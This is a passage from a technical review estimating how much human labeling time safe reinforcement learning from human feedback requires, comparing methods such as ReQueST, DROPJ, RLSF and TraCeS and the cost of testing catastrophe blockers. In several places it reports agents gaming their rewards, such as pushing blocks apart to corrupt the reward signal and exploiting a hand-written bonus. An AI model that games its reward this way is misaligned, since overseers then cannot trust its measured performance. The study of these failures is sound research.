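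The number of answers per user also matters. When Lin and Brown kept the total number of answers constant but collected fewer from each user, the agents became noticeably less safe. With only a few answers, the software can't infer what a user wants. If the user chooses the less dangerous of two dangerous clips, the software may treat that behavior as something the user likes. A larger set of answers also includes comparisons in which the user rejects such clips in favor of safe ones. For a fixed total, this favors asking each person many questions over asking many people a few.

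One user can also dominate the data. When Lin and Brown gave one simulated user ten times as many comparisons as each of the others, the single learned reward reflected that user's goal, and performance on other tasks fell. The skill-based method did much better because it keeps different users' goals separate.

All of these users were simulated by reward functions, and they agreed perfectly about what is unsafe. Lin and Brown acknowledge that real people may disagree. If some consider a close pass acceptable and others don't, the software could wrongly treat their disagreement about safety as a difference in goals, and learn a skill for close passes.

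### Getting more from each judgment

A labeler can also sort runs into groups, which software can turn into comparisons. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, use groups such as good, bad and very bad. If someone sorts 30 runs into three groups of ten, every run in a better group is preferred to every run in a worse one, so 30 decisions give 300 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, though, and 30 choices among three groups provide at most as much information as 48 yes-or-no answers (30 × log₂ 3 ≈ 47.5).

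The labeler also says how far apart the groups are. In one small example, an agent crosses a grid by a good route, a bad one or a slightly worse one, and the labeler says the gap between good and bad is about twice the gap between bad and worse. The method builds these margins into the Bradley–Terry formula, which otherwise treats every preference as equally important. PbCRL's dead zone addresses the same weakness, but it gets the extra information from a software setting instead of the labeler.

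Papadimitriou and Brown tested the approach on a point that moves across a plane with two forbidden regions, one with a penalty of 10 for entering and the other with a penalty of 100. Trained agents, not people, produced the runs. The software was given the ordinary reward and a short list of features that might be constraints, so it only had to learn which ones mattered and how much. PbCRL's neural network has thousands of adjustable weights, which is one reason to expect it to need more answers.

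Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, leave even less to learn. They start with a controller that is provably safe but overcautious, relax its safety requirements, and use preferences to choose its parameters. In the ideal case, each answer rules out half of the remaining settings, so finding the best of 1,000 would take about ten comparisons (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). Real answers are noisier and real questions less well chosen, but even 1,000 comparisons would be only a twentieth of PbCRL's budget. But engineers have to design the controller first, which requires a good model of the robot and a clear idea of the hazards it will meet.

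## What did it cost to have people judge imagined behavior before the agent acted?

In the largest experiment of this kind, people spent 160 hours recording careful play so that software could learn to imitate a game, but only 10 hours judging the imaginary video that the software then generated. The approach is attractive because a person can label a fall off a cliff without the agent having to fall. Normally an agent has to do something dangerous, or come close enough that an overseer stops it, as in Human Intervention RL, before anyone can label the danger.

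### Searching for scenes worth labeling

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". The method starts with a dynamics model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The network learns from recordings of random movements or of safe driving by an expert. Feeding each prediction back into the network as its next input generates whole trajectories that never happened.

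Most random trajectories would teach a labeler's software very little, so ReQueST searches for useful ones. For example, it looks for the actions that the current reward model rates most highly:

$$A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\ \sum_{t}\hat R(\hat o_t)$$

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *ô*ₜ is the observation that the dynamics model predicts at step *t* if the agent takes them, and *R̂* is the learned reward. Both models are neural networks, so the software can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total, and adjust the actions step by step. ReQueST runs four versions of this search:

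- The highest predicted reward exposes mistakes that an agent would exploit, such as a high score for driving on the wrong side of the road.
- The lowest predicted reward produces behavior that is probably unsafe.
- The greatest disagreement among several copies of the reward model shows where a label would settle the most doubt.
- The greatest novelty covers situations unlike those already labeled.

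The labeler gives each step of the generated trajectory a reward, the reward model trains on these rewards, and the cycle repeats until the labeler is satisfied. The agent starts acting only after that. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts the outcome of each, takes the first few actions of the best one, and then plans again.

*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes a small navigation test in which the agent trained in one corner of a square and was tested from the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that learned from the agent's own runs never learned about the trap, because the agent went straight to the goal. ReQueST generated positions in and around the trap, and with enough labels its agent stopped crashing altogether. In Car Racing, a video game in which a car has to stay off the grass, ReQueST's reward peaked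 near 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

Programs gave all the labels in both tasks. Reddy and colleagues plot their results against the number of queries but don't state a total. In Car Racing, the program couldn't look up whether the car was on the grass, because a car in an imagined image has no true position. The program was instead a model trained on many expert and random runs, according to *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026). Kazantzidis and colleagues later repeated the experiment with a person.

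### Apples, cliffs and contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the programs with paid contractors and moved ReQueST to a three-dimensional game. The agent sees an arena from a first-person view and collects three apples, one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent can fall off the edge. In the other, its reward depends on the distance between two red blocks, which it must not touch because moving them corrupts the signal.

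To supply data for the dynamics model, 20 contractors played for eight hours each and recorded about 15,000 trajectories. Their instructions were to explore every part of the arena, look at things from many angles, and collect apples only some of the time. The recordings contain about 10 million frames, which works out to 46 hours of play at 60 frames per second. The contractors therefore worked more than three hours for each hour of footage. Instructions, loading times and breaks probably account for much of the difference. Rahtz and colleagues also found that some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line.

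Contractors gave feedback by drawing reward sketches, which were curves showing how well the agent was doing at each moment of a short video. Moving the mouse across the drawing area played the video backward or forward. The curve was supposed to rise from 2.5 for a distant apple to 10 for a very close one, and to drop straight to −10 as soon as the agent got too close to the edge or a block.

One contractor drew 500 sketches of random trajectories in eight hours. Another 200 sketches, of trajectories that the software had optimized for high or low predicted reward, took two hours. Each clip was 50 steps long, so the contractors spent ten hours on less than ten minutes of footage (calculated). Rahtz and colleagues also report about 90 seconds per sketch, which would make the total 17.5 hours instead of 10.

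On either figure, recording play took longer than sketching, by a factor of 16 or 9. The totals are less certain because Rahtz and colleagues trained six dynamics models, one for each combination of hazard and arena size, and do not say whether the 160 hours cover one model or all six. If they cover one, the full study would have taken about 960 hours of play and 60 hours of sketching.

Much of the sketching effort probably went into teaching the agent about apples. The contractors judged distance to an apple on a fine scale but danger only as yes or no. When Rahtz and colleagues used only the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral", the agent struggled to collect even one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed it eating one, so there were hardly any "good" examples. A project that already had a reward function and needed people only to judge safety might need much less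 sketching.

### Fewer falls, but not zero

In the arena with the cliff, ReQueST reduced unsafe events during training by a factor of 3 to 20 compared with R2D2, a standard algorithm that learned by trial and error with the true reward and a penalty for falling. Even in the best case, R2D2's agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on the platform.

All of ReQueST's falls during training, of which there must have been at least 45 (900/20), were mistakes the contractors made while recording their play. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent these mistakes and suggest paying contractors to be more careful. In a real environment, though, the remaining danger would be in collecting this data, because the person doing it has to go near the hazard on purpose.

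ReQueST's agent was safer but collected only two of the three apples on average, compared with all three for R2D2 and one for an agent that moved at random. But with the red blocks, ReQueST was the only method that learned the task. R2D2's agent pushed the blocks apart to give itself a permanently high reward and barely collected apples.

The sketches in these experiments rewarded being close to an apple, so an agent could have scored well by standing next to one. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written rule that gave a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it would when an apple disappeared. The agent sometimes triggered the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away. People giving feedback on imaginary video had not caught this cheating before the agent was deployed.

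### More play or more sketches?

The agent's performance leveled off after about 250 sketches, which take roughly 3.6 hours at the average pace. The dynamics model could use far more data. In a separate test by Rahtz and colleagues, its errors fell steadily as the data grew to 100,000 computer-generated trajectories of random actions. Recording that many by hand works out to about 1,070 hours at the contractors' pace. Even the largest model produced blurred and unstable scenes, and the researchers suspect that its design was the main limit by then.

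Some of this effort could be avoided if people already do the task for other reasons, since their ordinary work would supply the recordings. But skilled people rarely explore. A year of footage from careful commuters might rarely show how a car behaves near the edge of the road, which is what the labeler most needs to see.

### Letting the labeler drive

When Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST in Car Racing with a real person, the best model took 3,675 labels, one for each of 49 steps in 75 clips. At 1.66 seconds per label, the labeling took about 102 minutes. The person also waited 242 minutes because the software needed more than three minutes to generate each clip. Rahtz and colleagues avoided most of this waiting by generating clips in two large batches, although that gives the labeler fewer chances to correct the reward model.

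Kazantzidis and colleagues' method, DROPJ, replaces the search with a human user, who drives the car inside the learned simulator for ten 30-second episodes and deliberately includes some unsafe driving. The software then picks random pairs of 20-step clips from this driving. The labeler says whether each clip in a pair is safe, and chooses the better one only if both are.

This avoids the redundant comparisons that PbCRL collected, because nobody has to compare a safe clip with an unsafe one. The safe clip in such a pair gets a training target of 1, while the better of two safe clips gets 0.75. If the reward model starts undecided, at 0.5, a safety judgment therefore has twice as much effect on it as a performance judgment. But two unsafe clips count as equally bad, so the agent cannot learn that brushing the grass is better than driving deep into it.

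DROPJ's best model used 500 queries at 7.9 seconds each, or 66 minutes in total. The method also shows the labeler unsafe behavior far more often than ordinary supervision does. In a set of 600 queries, 325 (54%) contained at least one unsafe clip, whereas only 0.6% of the labels in the Pong experiment marked a catastrophe.

A second person labeled the same pairs of clips. Among the pairs neither person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of those with an unsafe clip and 23% of those without one. The agent trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass in testing and scored about 2,090. An agent that learned by trial and error with the true reward scored about 2,800, but it first took about 50,000 steps on the grass.

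The table compares how much human time these experiments took. Figures with an asterisk are calculated, and those for recorded play in Car Racing are based on the assumption that a real episode took 30 seconds, the same as an imaginary one.

| Experiment | Recording real play | Driving in the learned simulator | Judging imagined clips | Waiting for clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST, apples | 160 hours | none | 10 hours | not reported |
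| ReQueST, Car Racing | 5 hours* | none | 1.7 hours | 4 hours |
| DROPJ, Car Racing | 5 hours* | 5 minutes | 1.1 hours | none |
| DROPJ, with potholes and other cars | 6.7 hours* | 30 minutes* | 3.8 hours* | none |

Recording play took the most time in every row, but the Car Racing figure may be much higher than necessary. Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 recorded episodes because the dynamics model's prediction error was no longer falling. When they cut the number to 25, the model could barely reproduce a turn, yet the DROPJ agent drove only slightly worse. With 10 episodes, the agent could no longer drive properly. Twenty-five episodes would take about 13 minutes to record, which is less time than judging the clips took. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety. In this simple game, the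 agent also didn't need especially accurate predictions. The version with potholes and other cars normally needed more recordings.

### Hazards the footage leaves out

People can judge imagined behavior only when the dynamics model renders it clearly. In the apple game, apples flickered in and out of view, and long sequences sometimes became a jumble of colors. Contractors were told to draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening. They gave the same value for looking at a blank wall, so a blurred fall could enter the training data as harmless. DROPJ's labelers could skip such queries instead, and both skipped 172 of the 600, or 29%. Some of those queries were ambiguous for other reasons, but labelers still spent time on every query they skipped without producing a label.

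Imagined footage can also look plausible but be wrong. If a red block was out of sight in the first frame, the dynamics model put blocks in arbitrary places. The agent learns nothing about where the real block is from such a scene, even if a labeler marks it correctly.

How much of a hazard the recordings must show depends on the hazard. Rahtz and colleagues removed every trajectory with an unsafe event, trained new models and collected new sketches. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. The recordings still showed the edge from nearby, and the contractors marked getting close to it as unsafe, so the recordings didn't need to include a fall. That wouldn't work for a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, because nothing looks dangerous until the cup is falling. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording the robot dropping plastic cups, and Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend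 including past failures or controlled accidents in the data. Both proposals bring back some of the staged failures that imagined footage was meant to avoid.

Image generators could add hazards that nobody has recorded. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes using them to make images that test a robot's judgment. One AI model proposes a dangerous change to a real photograph, another draws it, and people vote on which response to the scene is best. Because the images are stills, they don't show what would happen after each action. For video predictions, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) proposes having AI models label the safety of generated scenes, which would reduce labeling time but would not add the missing hazards.

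Labeling real failures can be quicker than judging imagined behavior where the failures do little damage. In a list of answers to common questions, Nakamura and colleagues report that their lead author labeled all 1,300 recorded trajectories of their candy-spilling robot arm in about 2.5 hours. This figure replaces the estimates of 3.6 to 43 hours given earlier. Each trajectory took about seven seconds because the labeler only had to mark the frame where the failure began. A reward sketch took at least seven times as long and covered less than a second of play.

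The safety of imagined training also depends on whether researchers can tell when it is finished. In principle, they could run the trained agent in the learned simulator to check for dangerous behavior, but Rahtz and colleagues found that their dynamics models were not accurate enough for this. They chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual game, which they acknowledge would not be possible with a real hazard.

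## Do simulated labelers understate the real cost?

A program supplied 7.9 million labels for one Point Goal agent. A person would need about 1,750 hours, or 44 weeks of full-time work, to give that many at the 0.8 seconds per label that Saunders and colleagues measured in Pong. At a tenth of a second per label, the fastest pace they thought possible, it would take about 220 hours. Chirra and colleagues trained six agents on the task to average out chance, so labeling for the published result would take a person about 10,500 hours at the slower pace or 1,300 at the faster one (all totals calculated).

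Label counts can overstate or understate the human time needed, however. Point Circle took only 890 labels, or 12 minutes of labeling at the Pong pace. But someone has to watch a 500-step run for each label. Watching all the runs takes 12 hours at ten steps per second, or 2.5 hours at fifty.

The table converts several simulated budgets into hours for one trained agent. RLSF is Chirra and colleagues' method, and TraCeS is Low and colleagues' method. All the hours are calculated, assuming full-length runs played at ten steps per second. A person needs at least the longer of the two times.

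| Task and method | Labels | Playing every run once | Deciding, at 0.8 s per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, RLSF | 7.9 million | 219 hours | 1,754 hours |
| Driving on a blocked road, RLSF | 624,000 | 17 hours | 139 hours |
| CarRun, TraCeS | 353,000 | 49 hours | 79 hours |
| Ant, TraCeS | 233,000 | 129 hours | 52 hours |
| HalfCheetah, RLSF | 4,113 | 114 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Point Circle, RLSF | 890 | 12 hours | 0.2 hours |

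For HalfCheetah, multiplying the number of labels by the seconds per label gives less than an hour, but the job takes at least 114 hours. For Point Goal, the same calculation probably overestimates the time, because a person could label a run faster than by judging 1,000 frames one at a time.

### Judgments only a program can make

The simulated labelers in these experiments read exact positions and speeds from the simulator. In HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, Chirra and colleagues set the speed limit at half the top speed of an agent trained without one. A person watching a video could not reliably tell 49% of that top speed, which is within the limit, from 51%, which is over it.

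Biased Pendulum, in which a cart balances a pole, is harder still. The agent earns the full reward when the cart is left of −0.01 on the simulator's scale and breaks the safety rule when it is left of −0.015, so the best safe position is a strip 0.005 units wide. In TraCeS's tasks, the labeler also has to notice when a run passes 25 unsafe steps, which would mean counting them at ten per second.

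Displaying the robot's speed or position would solve this, but software that can show the speed next to the limit can also assign the label. Researchers use these tasks as substitutes for hazards that only people can judge. Those hazards may well be easier to see, but the experiments don't show how accurately people would judge them. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and call for tests with real people.

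### Mistakes and unanswered questions

*B-Pref*, the benchmark with imperfect simulated teachers, tests what some human failings do to learning. Its teachers compare two clips of *H* steps using a formula with two adjustable settings:

$$P(\text{first preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\big(r^{(1)}_t-r^{(2)}_t\big)$$

Here *r* is the true reward at each step of a clip, and β controls how consistently the teacher picks the better clip. A perfect teacher has an infinite β. The noisy teacher has β = 1, so it picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, but only 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5 (calculated). γ controls how much weight the teacher gives to earlier steps. The short-sighted teacher has γ = 0.9, so in a 50-step clip the first step counts for about 0.6% as much as the last. If people judged safety this way, a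 near miss at the start of a clip would hardly affect their answer.

Another teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, no matter how obvious the right one is. Of the last two, one skips a pair when neither clip shows anything worthwhile, and the other marks close pairs as ties.

The benchmark covers two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten repetitions of each experiment. Two standard methods of learning from comparisons often performed poorly with the noisy teacher and the teacher that made mistakes. Label smoothing, a common way to make training less sensitive to wrong labels, did not help. But with Quadruped, a four-legged robot that is hard to control, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties produced better results than the perfect teacher. Letting labelers say they can't tell may therefore be more useful than forcing them to choose.

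A skipped question still takes time. The two people who labeled clips for DROPJ skipped 29% of them. At that rate, getting 1,000 usable answers would require asking about 1,400 questions (calculated).

Choosing informative questions may also save less with people than with programs. In the Quadruped tests, selecting pairs for which the learning software's predictions were uncertain gave the best results but also produced more ties. A person would probably find these pairs hardest, while a program answers them as quickly as any others and, unless it imitates human error, just as accurately.

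Low and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong safe/unsafe labels. They flipped each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, both in pretraining and while the agent learned, and kept the budget at 1,000 labeled runs. The cost limit was 25.

| Task | Average cost, no errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | Reward kept with 20% wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 93% |
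| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 | 92% |
| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 | 63% |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 | 81% |

Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for three of the four tasks. On Hopper, however, the agent exceeded the limit by about a third with only 5% of its labels wrong. With 20% wrong, three of the four tasks were over the limit. Hopper's results varied so much between repetitions that its costs do not rise steadily with the error rate, so a project that trains a single agent could do much better or worse than the average.

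Human mistakes would also form a different pattern from random label flips. With checkpoints every 20 steps, a 1,000-step run has 50 labels, and random flips at a rate of 10% make about five of them wrong. Those five are usually scattered among correct labels, which helps the software discount them. A person who notices a violation 100 steps late also gets five labels wrong, but these are consecutive and all wrongly marked "safe". If the person is always late, more labels from them won't correct the error.

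For random errors, information theory gives a rough idea of how much the budget would have to grow. If safe and unsafe labels are equally common, a label that is wrong with probability *e* carries this fraction of the information in a correct one:

$$1+e\log_2 e+(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

The fraction is 0.71 for an error rate of 5%, 0.53 for 10% and 0.28 for 20%. A project would therefore need at least 1.4, 1.9 or 3.6 times as many labels to get the same amount of information. If three people labeled everything and the majority decided, a 20% error rate would fall to about 10% and a 10% rate to about 3%, but this would take three times as many labels. Both calculations assume independent errors, but people who misread the same blurred or ambiguous scene would tend to make the same mistake.

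### Work between the labels

In RLSF, the labeler is supposed to watch the whole run before judging its segments. A simulated labeler doesn't need to, but a person labeling Point Goal would spend 219 hours watching runs, in addition to 1,754 hours making decisions (both figures are calculated).

Labeling would also delay training. TraCeS updates its cost estimates whenever it has labels for at least 20 new runs. For Ant, watching 20 runs takes 33 minutes. At the computing speed that Low and colleagues report, all 10 million training steps take about 4.4 hours, but a person would need 129 hours just to watch the selected runs. With one labeler working eight hours a day, training would take more than three weeks (all calculated). Twenty people could watch one run each and finish a round in under two minutes, if they were all available whenever a new batch arrived.

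Fatigue also adds to the calendar time for human labelers, whereas the simulated teachers in *B-Pref* are as accurate on their last question as on their first. If people could label for only about two hours a day, as the rest breaks in Li and colleagues' driving experiment imply, the Point Goal labels would take one person about three and a half years instead of 44 weeks. Labeling recordings is less demanding than live supervision because people can pause, so the true figure is probably in between.

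Somebody also has to train the labelers and check their work. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting 20,000 Road Runner labels. At the same rate, correcting the labels for Point Goal would take about 130 hours (calculated). Hired checkers may take longer, since they would know the rule less well.

The largest hidden source of labeling work may be the experiments that aren't part of the final result. Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling in Biased Pendulum with other ways of choosing runs, giving each alternative 4,000 labeled runs in each of three repetitions. If they tested the four combinations of selection method and schedule in their main comparison, the alternatives used 48,000 labeled runs. That is 12 times the labeling budget they report for training one agent on that task, and about 1,300 hours of footage (calculated). They also tested different segment lengths,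 cost thresholds and amounts of stored feedback.

A company that adopted the method could avoid repeating all of this by training one agent instead of six and starting with the published settings. But the best settings vary between tasks. In Point Goal, for example, segment length made the difference between good and poor results, and a team learns that a length works poorly by collecting labels that turn out to be of little use.

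### What happened with human labelers

The human study by Low and colleagues shows that TraCeS can learn something from a small number of real labels. They switched off HalfCheetah's usual reward, so the robot learned only from a person's judgments of whether it fell within 150 steps. Each repetition used 100 labeled runs. The labeler then judged ten new runs from each of three repetitions without knowing which method had produced them.

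The robot stayed upright in 20 of 30 test runs (66.7%) with TraCeS, 15 (50.0%) with RLSF and 10 (33.3%) with the simpler method that also had to learn the cost and the threshold. TraCeS led RLSF by only five runs, which could easily be due to chance.

In the human study, the labels for one repetition cover 15,000 steps, or about 25 minutes of footage. The program labeled about 180 times as much in the main HalfCheetah experiment (both figures are calculated). The person also labeled falls instead of speed-limit violations, and falls are much easier to see. The study had no matching group of robots trained on a program's labels, so it can't show whether the person's labels worked better or worse than a program's.

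Larger projects with human labelers have mostly studied performance rather than safety. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) argue that scripted teachers unrealistically combine perfect expertise with unlimited feedback. They cite a small experiment in *Preference Transformer* in which human and scripted answers often differed. Their system is an online platform where many people can label recordings at once.

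Crowd workers gave feedback on more than 15 million steps from 30 tasks, and two rounds of filtering removed unreliable answers. The resulting agents performed competitively with those trained on carefully designed reward functions. Crowds can therefore provide useful labels in large numbers, but some simulated experiments use far more labels per task. One Point Goal agent used simulated labels on 7.9 million steps, more than half as many as the crowd covered for all 30 tasks.

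*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that people can do better than a program. In its method, HuGE, people choose which of two images shows a robot closer to completing its task. In the main test, 109 volunteers from 13 countries gave 2,678 answers to help a simulated robot arm learn to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. A typical session of 30 answers took less than two minutes. At that rate, each answer took under four seconds and all of them took less than three hours (calculated).

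The robot learned better from the volunteers than from a program. Torne and colleagues suggest that human answers may contain more information than the program's simple formula, which scored the robot mainly by how close the arm was to the next handle and how far each door had opened. The robot also learned better from the volunteers than from four people who gave 1,670 answers, but the two groups gave different numbers of answers, which makes that comparison hard to interpret.

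In the safety experiments, people could not have beaten the program in this way. The cost function that supplies the labels also grades the finished agent, so any human answer that differs from it counts as an error. If a person marks a fast pass as dangerous when the cost function allows it, the person may be right, but the agent will earn less reward in the test. Simulated tests can show how many labels are needed to reproduce a cost function, but not whether people could teach a better safety rule with the same number.

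HuGE also tolerates mistakes that would be more serious in safety training. The answers only influence where the robot explores. The robot learns how to act by treating every state it has reached as if it had been the goal, so a wrong answer wastes time but doesn't teach it the wrong behavior. When Torne and colleagues added a lot of noise to simulated answers, the robot still succeeded but took longer. But in RLSF and TraCeS, wrong labels change the costs that the agent learns to avoid.

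### How people could get by with fewer labels

The strongest reason to think that simulated budgets are too high is that a program can label every step separately without human effort, so researchers can choose the scheme that makes learning easiest. A person could watch a Point Goal run and mark only where each collision starts and ends. Yuan and colleagues' platform has a similar option, in which people mark the few moments that matter in a long run.

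The next table compares ways of labeling the same 7,892 Point Goal runs, including some of the extra work described above. All the hours are calculated.

| How a person labels the runs | Hours | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per step | 1,754 | 0.8 seconds per verdict |
| The same, after watching each run | 1,973 | Playback at ten steps per second |
| Three people judge every step | 5,261 | 0.8 seconds per verdict, no prior viewing |
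| One verdict per ten steps | 395 | One second of playback and 0.8 seconds to decide |
| Marking the start and end of each collision | 254 | Four collisions per run, two seconds per mark |

Marking collisions takes about a seventh as long as judging each step, and the software could still turn the marks into a label for every step. The assumption of four collisions per run comes from dividing the cost limit of 40 unsafe steps by ten steps per collision. An untrained agent would hit more obstacles, and the marks would be off by a few steps. Most of the 254 hours is playback. Playing the runs four times as fast would cut playback to 55 hours, but a ten-step collision would then last only a quarter of a second and be easy to miss.

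People can also stop watching a TraCeS run once it exceeds the limit on unsafe steps, because every later label must be the same. If the limit is 25 and a robot speeds at every step, the labeler can stop after 2.6 seconds of playback and skip the rest of the 100-second run. This helps most early in training. Once the agent behaves well, the labeler has to watch nearly every run to the end to confirm that it stays within the limit.

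A person may also be able to explain a hazard. Yuan and colleagues' platform lets labelers draw boxes around the objects that matter in an image, or have software outline everything and then deselect whatever is irrelevant. A box around an obstacle marks the relevant part of the image, which the learning software would otherwise have to work out from many labeled steps. RLSF and TraCeS learn only from verdicts, so they cannot use such explanations. If people could fully describe the hazard, researchers could write the cost function themselves.

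People can also answer several questions after one viewing. Yuan and colleagues let people compare two clips separately on different qualities, giving speed, safety and rule-following as examples for driving. This wouldn't reduce the labeling effort for a safety experiment on its own, but a project that already needs human feedback on performance could add a safety question without showing every clip again.

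Finally, people can stop labeling when they decide that the agent has learned enough. A person labeling for TraCeS might have stopped at around 1,000 runs, which were enough to meet the cost limit. But stopping too soon is risky, since the first Road Runner blocker also worked well initially.

These savings apply mainly to RLSF's Goal, Push and driving tasks and to TraCeS's checkpoint labels. They would save little time on HalfCheetah under RLSF, which already has one label per run, or on PbCRL's comparisons of 1,000-step runs. Labelers spend nearly all their time watching in both cases, so only fewer runs, shorter clips or faster playback would help much.

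Waiting is easier to reduce. In HuGE, the robot keeps training if nobody answers a question within 30 seconds. One annotator gave about 130 answers while a real robot learned to pick up and place objects. At four seconds each, that is less than nine minutes of work spread over at least 20 hours (calculated). A robot learning about safety could also keep training, but with an outdated cost function just when its behavior was becoming unfamiliar.

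In HuGE's simulated tests, longer gaps between rounds of questions reduced the number of labels needed but lengthened training. Torne and colleagues therefore suggest asking less often in simulation, where extra practice is easy to run, and more often on a real robot, where practice is usually the bottleneck.

### What a paper should report

Even careful studies can leave doubt about their budgets. For the pick-and-place robot, Torne and colleagues give about 20 hours of training in the main text and about 30 in the appendix. Readers could check a labeling budget if a paper reported at least the following:

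- whether a person or a program gave the labels, how many people took part, and the exact rule they followed
- the numbers of queries, labels and steps shown, including skipped questions and discarded answers
- the length of each clip, the time that one simulator step represents, and the playback speed
- the hours people spent labeling, with training, checking and waiting listed separately
- the labels used for pretraining, tuning, failed runs and final tests, as well as the number of repetitions
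- how often two people, or one person at two different times, disagreed about the same clip

Researchers who use only a simulated labeler can't report human hours, but they could ask a person to label a small random sample of runs. Watching 100 runs of 1,000 steps each would take about 2.8 hours at ten steps per second, and would give a measured time per label and a rough error rate. If the person disagreed with the program on 10 of the 100 runs, the true disagreement rate would probably be between about 5% and 18% (calculated). The researchers would also learn whether a person can see the hazard at all.

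## How would the budgets grow with rarer hazards, richer environments and longer tasks?

Labeling time grows in proportion to the rarity of the hazard. The Pong blocker took 4.4 hours of labeling with an untrained agent that attempted a catastrophe once every 166 observations. Scaling up proportionally, one attempt per 100,000 observations would have required about 2,700 hours. Richer environments add more kinds of hazard, and some make each judgment slower. In long computer tasks by AI agents, people take roughly 20 to 50 minutes to judge each run and often disagree about where it went wrong.

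### Careful agents are expensive to label

Saunders and colleagues used their formula for human time (time per observation *t* × observation-to-catastrophe ratio ρ × number of catastrophe examples *N*) to ask what would have happened if their Pong agent had already learned to avoid the forbidden strip in a similar game. Its ρ would have been about 100,000 from the start:

$$0.8\ \text{seconds}\times 100{,}000\times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

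That is about 111 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour days (arithmetic). The blocker would have had the same thing to learn, but the person would have watched 600 times as many harmless frames for each useful one.

A careful agent may still need a blocker, because its caution may not carry over from one game to the next and may not last. After the Pong agent had mastered the game, the probability that it would take a certain catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents that learn quickly can also increase the amount of human labeling needed, because they soon stop making the mistakes that the blocker needs as examples.

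In Montezuma's Revenge, a game set in a maze of rooms, the hazards are rare because they are hard to reach. If walking off a ledge counts as a catastrophe, a person has to watch until the agent has visited every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this might take 100 million frames with the algorithms of 2017, and that a person would need at least a year to oversee them. A year is close to the minimum, since the job takes 347 eight-hour days even at a tenth of a second per frame. At the Pong pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, it takes 2,778 days, or about 11 years (calculated here, assuming 250 working days a year).

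All three games in their own experiments had catastrophes right at the start. If the overseer had needed to wait until the Road Runner agent reached the second level, they expected the labor would have grown by orders of magnitude.

### The cost of proof

Somebody also has to check that the blocker works, which can take far more catastrophes than training it. Suppose it misses each catastrophe with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of *n* test catastrophes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a blocker this unreliable should have only a 5% chance of passing the test, then

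$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 10,000, the blocker has to catch about 30,000 catastrophes in a row. If it misses one, the test needs about 47,000 catastrophes in total. Even if the researchers had kept all 120 Pong catastrophes for testing, a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 2.5%.

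All the figures in the table are calculated, and the labeling times assume 0.8 seconds per observation. A "ready stock" means somebody has already collected the catastrophes, so the labeler only has to confirm each one.

| Purpose | Catastrophes | Ready stock | ρ = 166 | ρ = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the Pong blocker | 120 | 1.6 minutes | 4.4 hours | 2,667 hours |
| Showing a miss rate below 1% | 300 | 4 minutes | 11 hours | 6,667 hours |
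| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 40 minutes | 111 hours | 66,667 hours |
| Below 0.01% | 30,000 | 6.7 hours | 1,107 hours | 666,667 hours |

The last figure is about 333 years of full-time work. If examples of catastrophes are already available, the same proof takes less than one working day, so a project with a very careful agent has to produce catastrophes for the test instead of waiting for them.

The test catastrophes must be independent, so twenty frames of a paddle drifting toward the strip count as one test. The tests must also resemble what the blocker will face later. The Road Runner agent eventually learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it, and testing the blocker on ordinary deaths would not have shown that it failed there.

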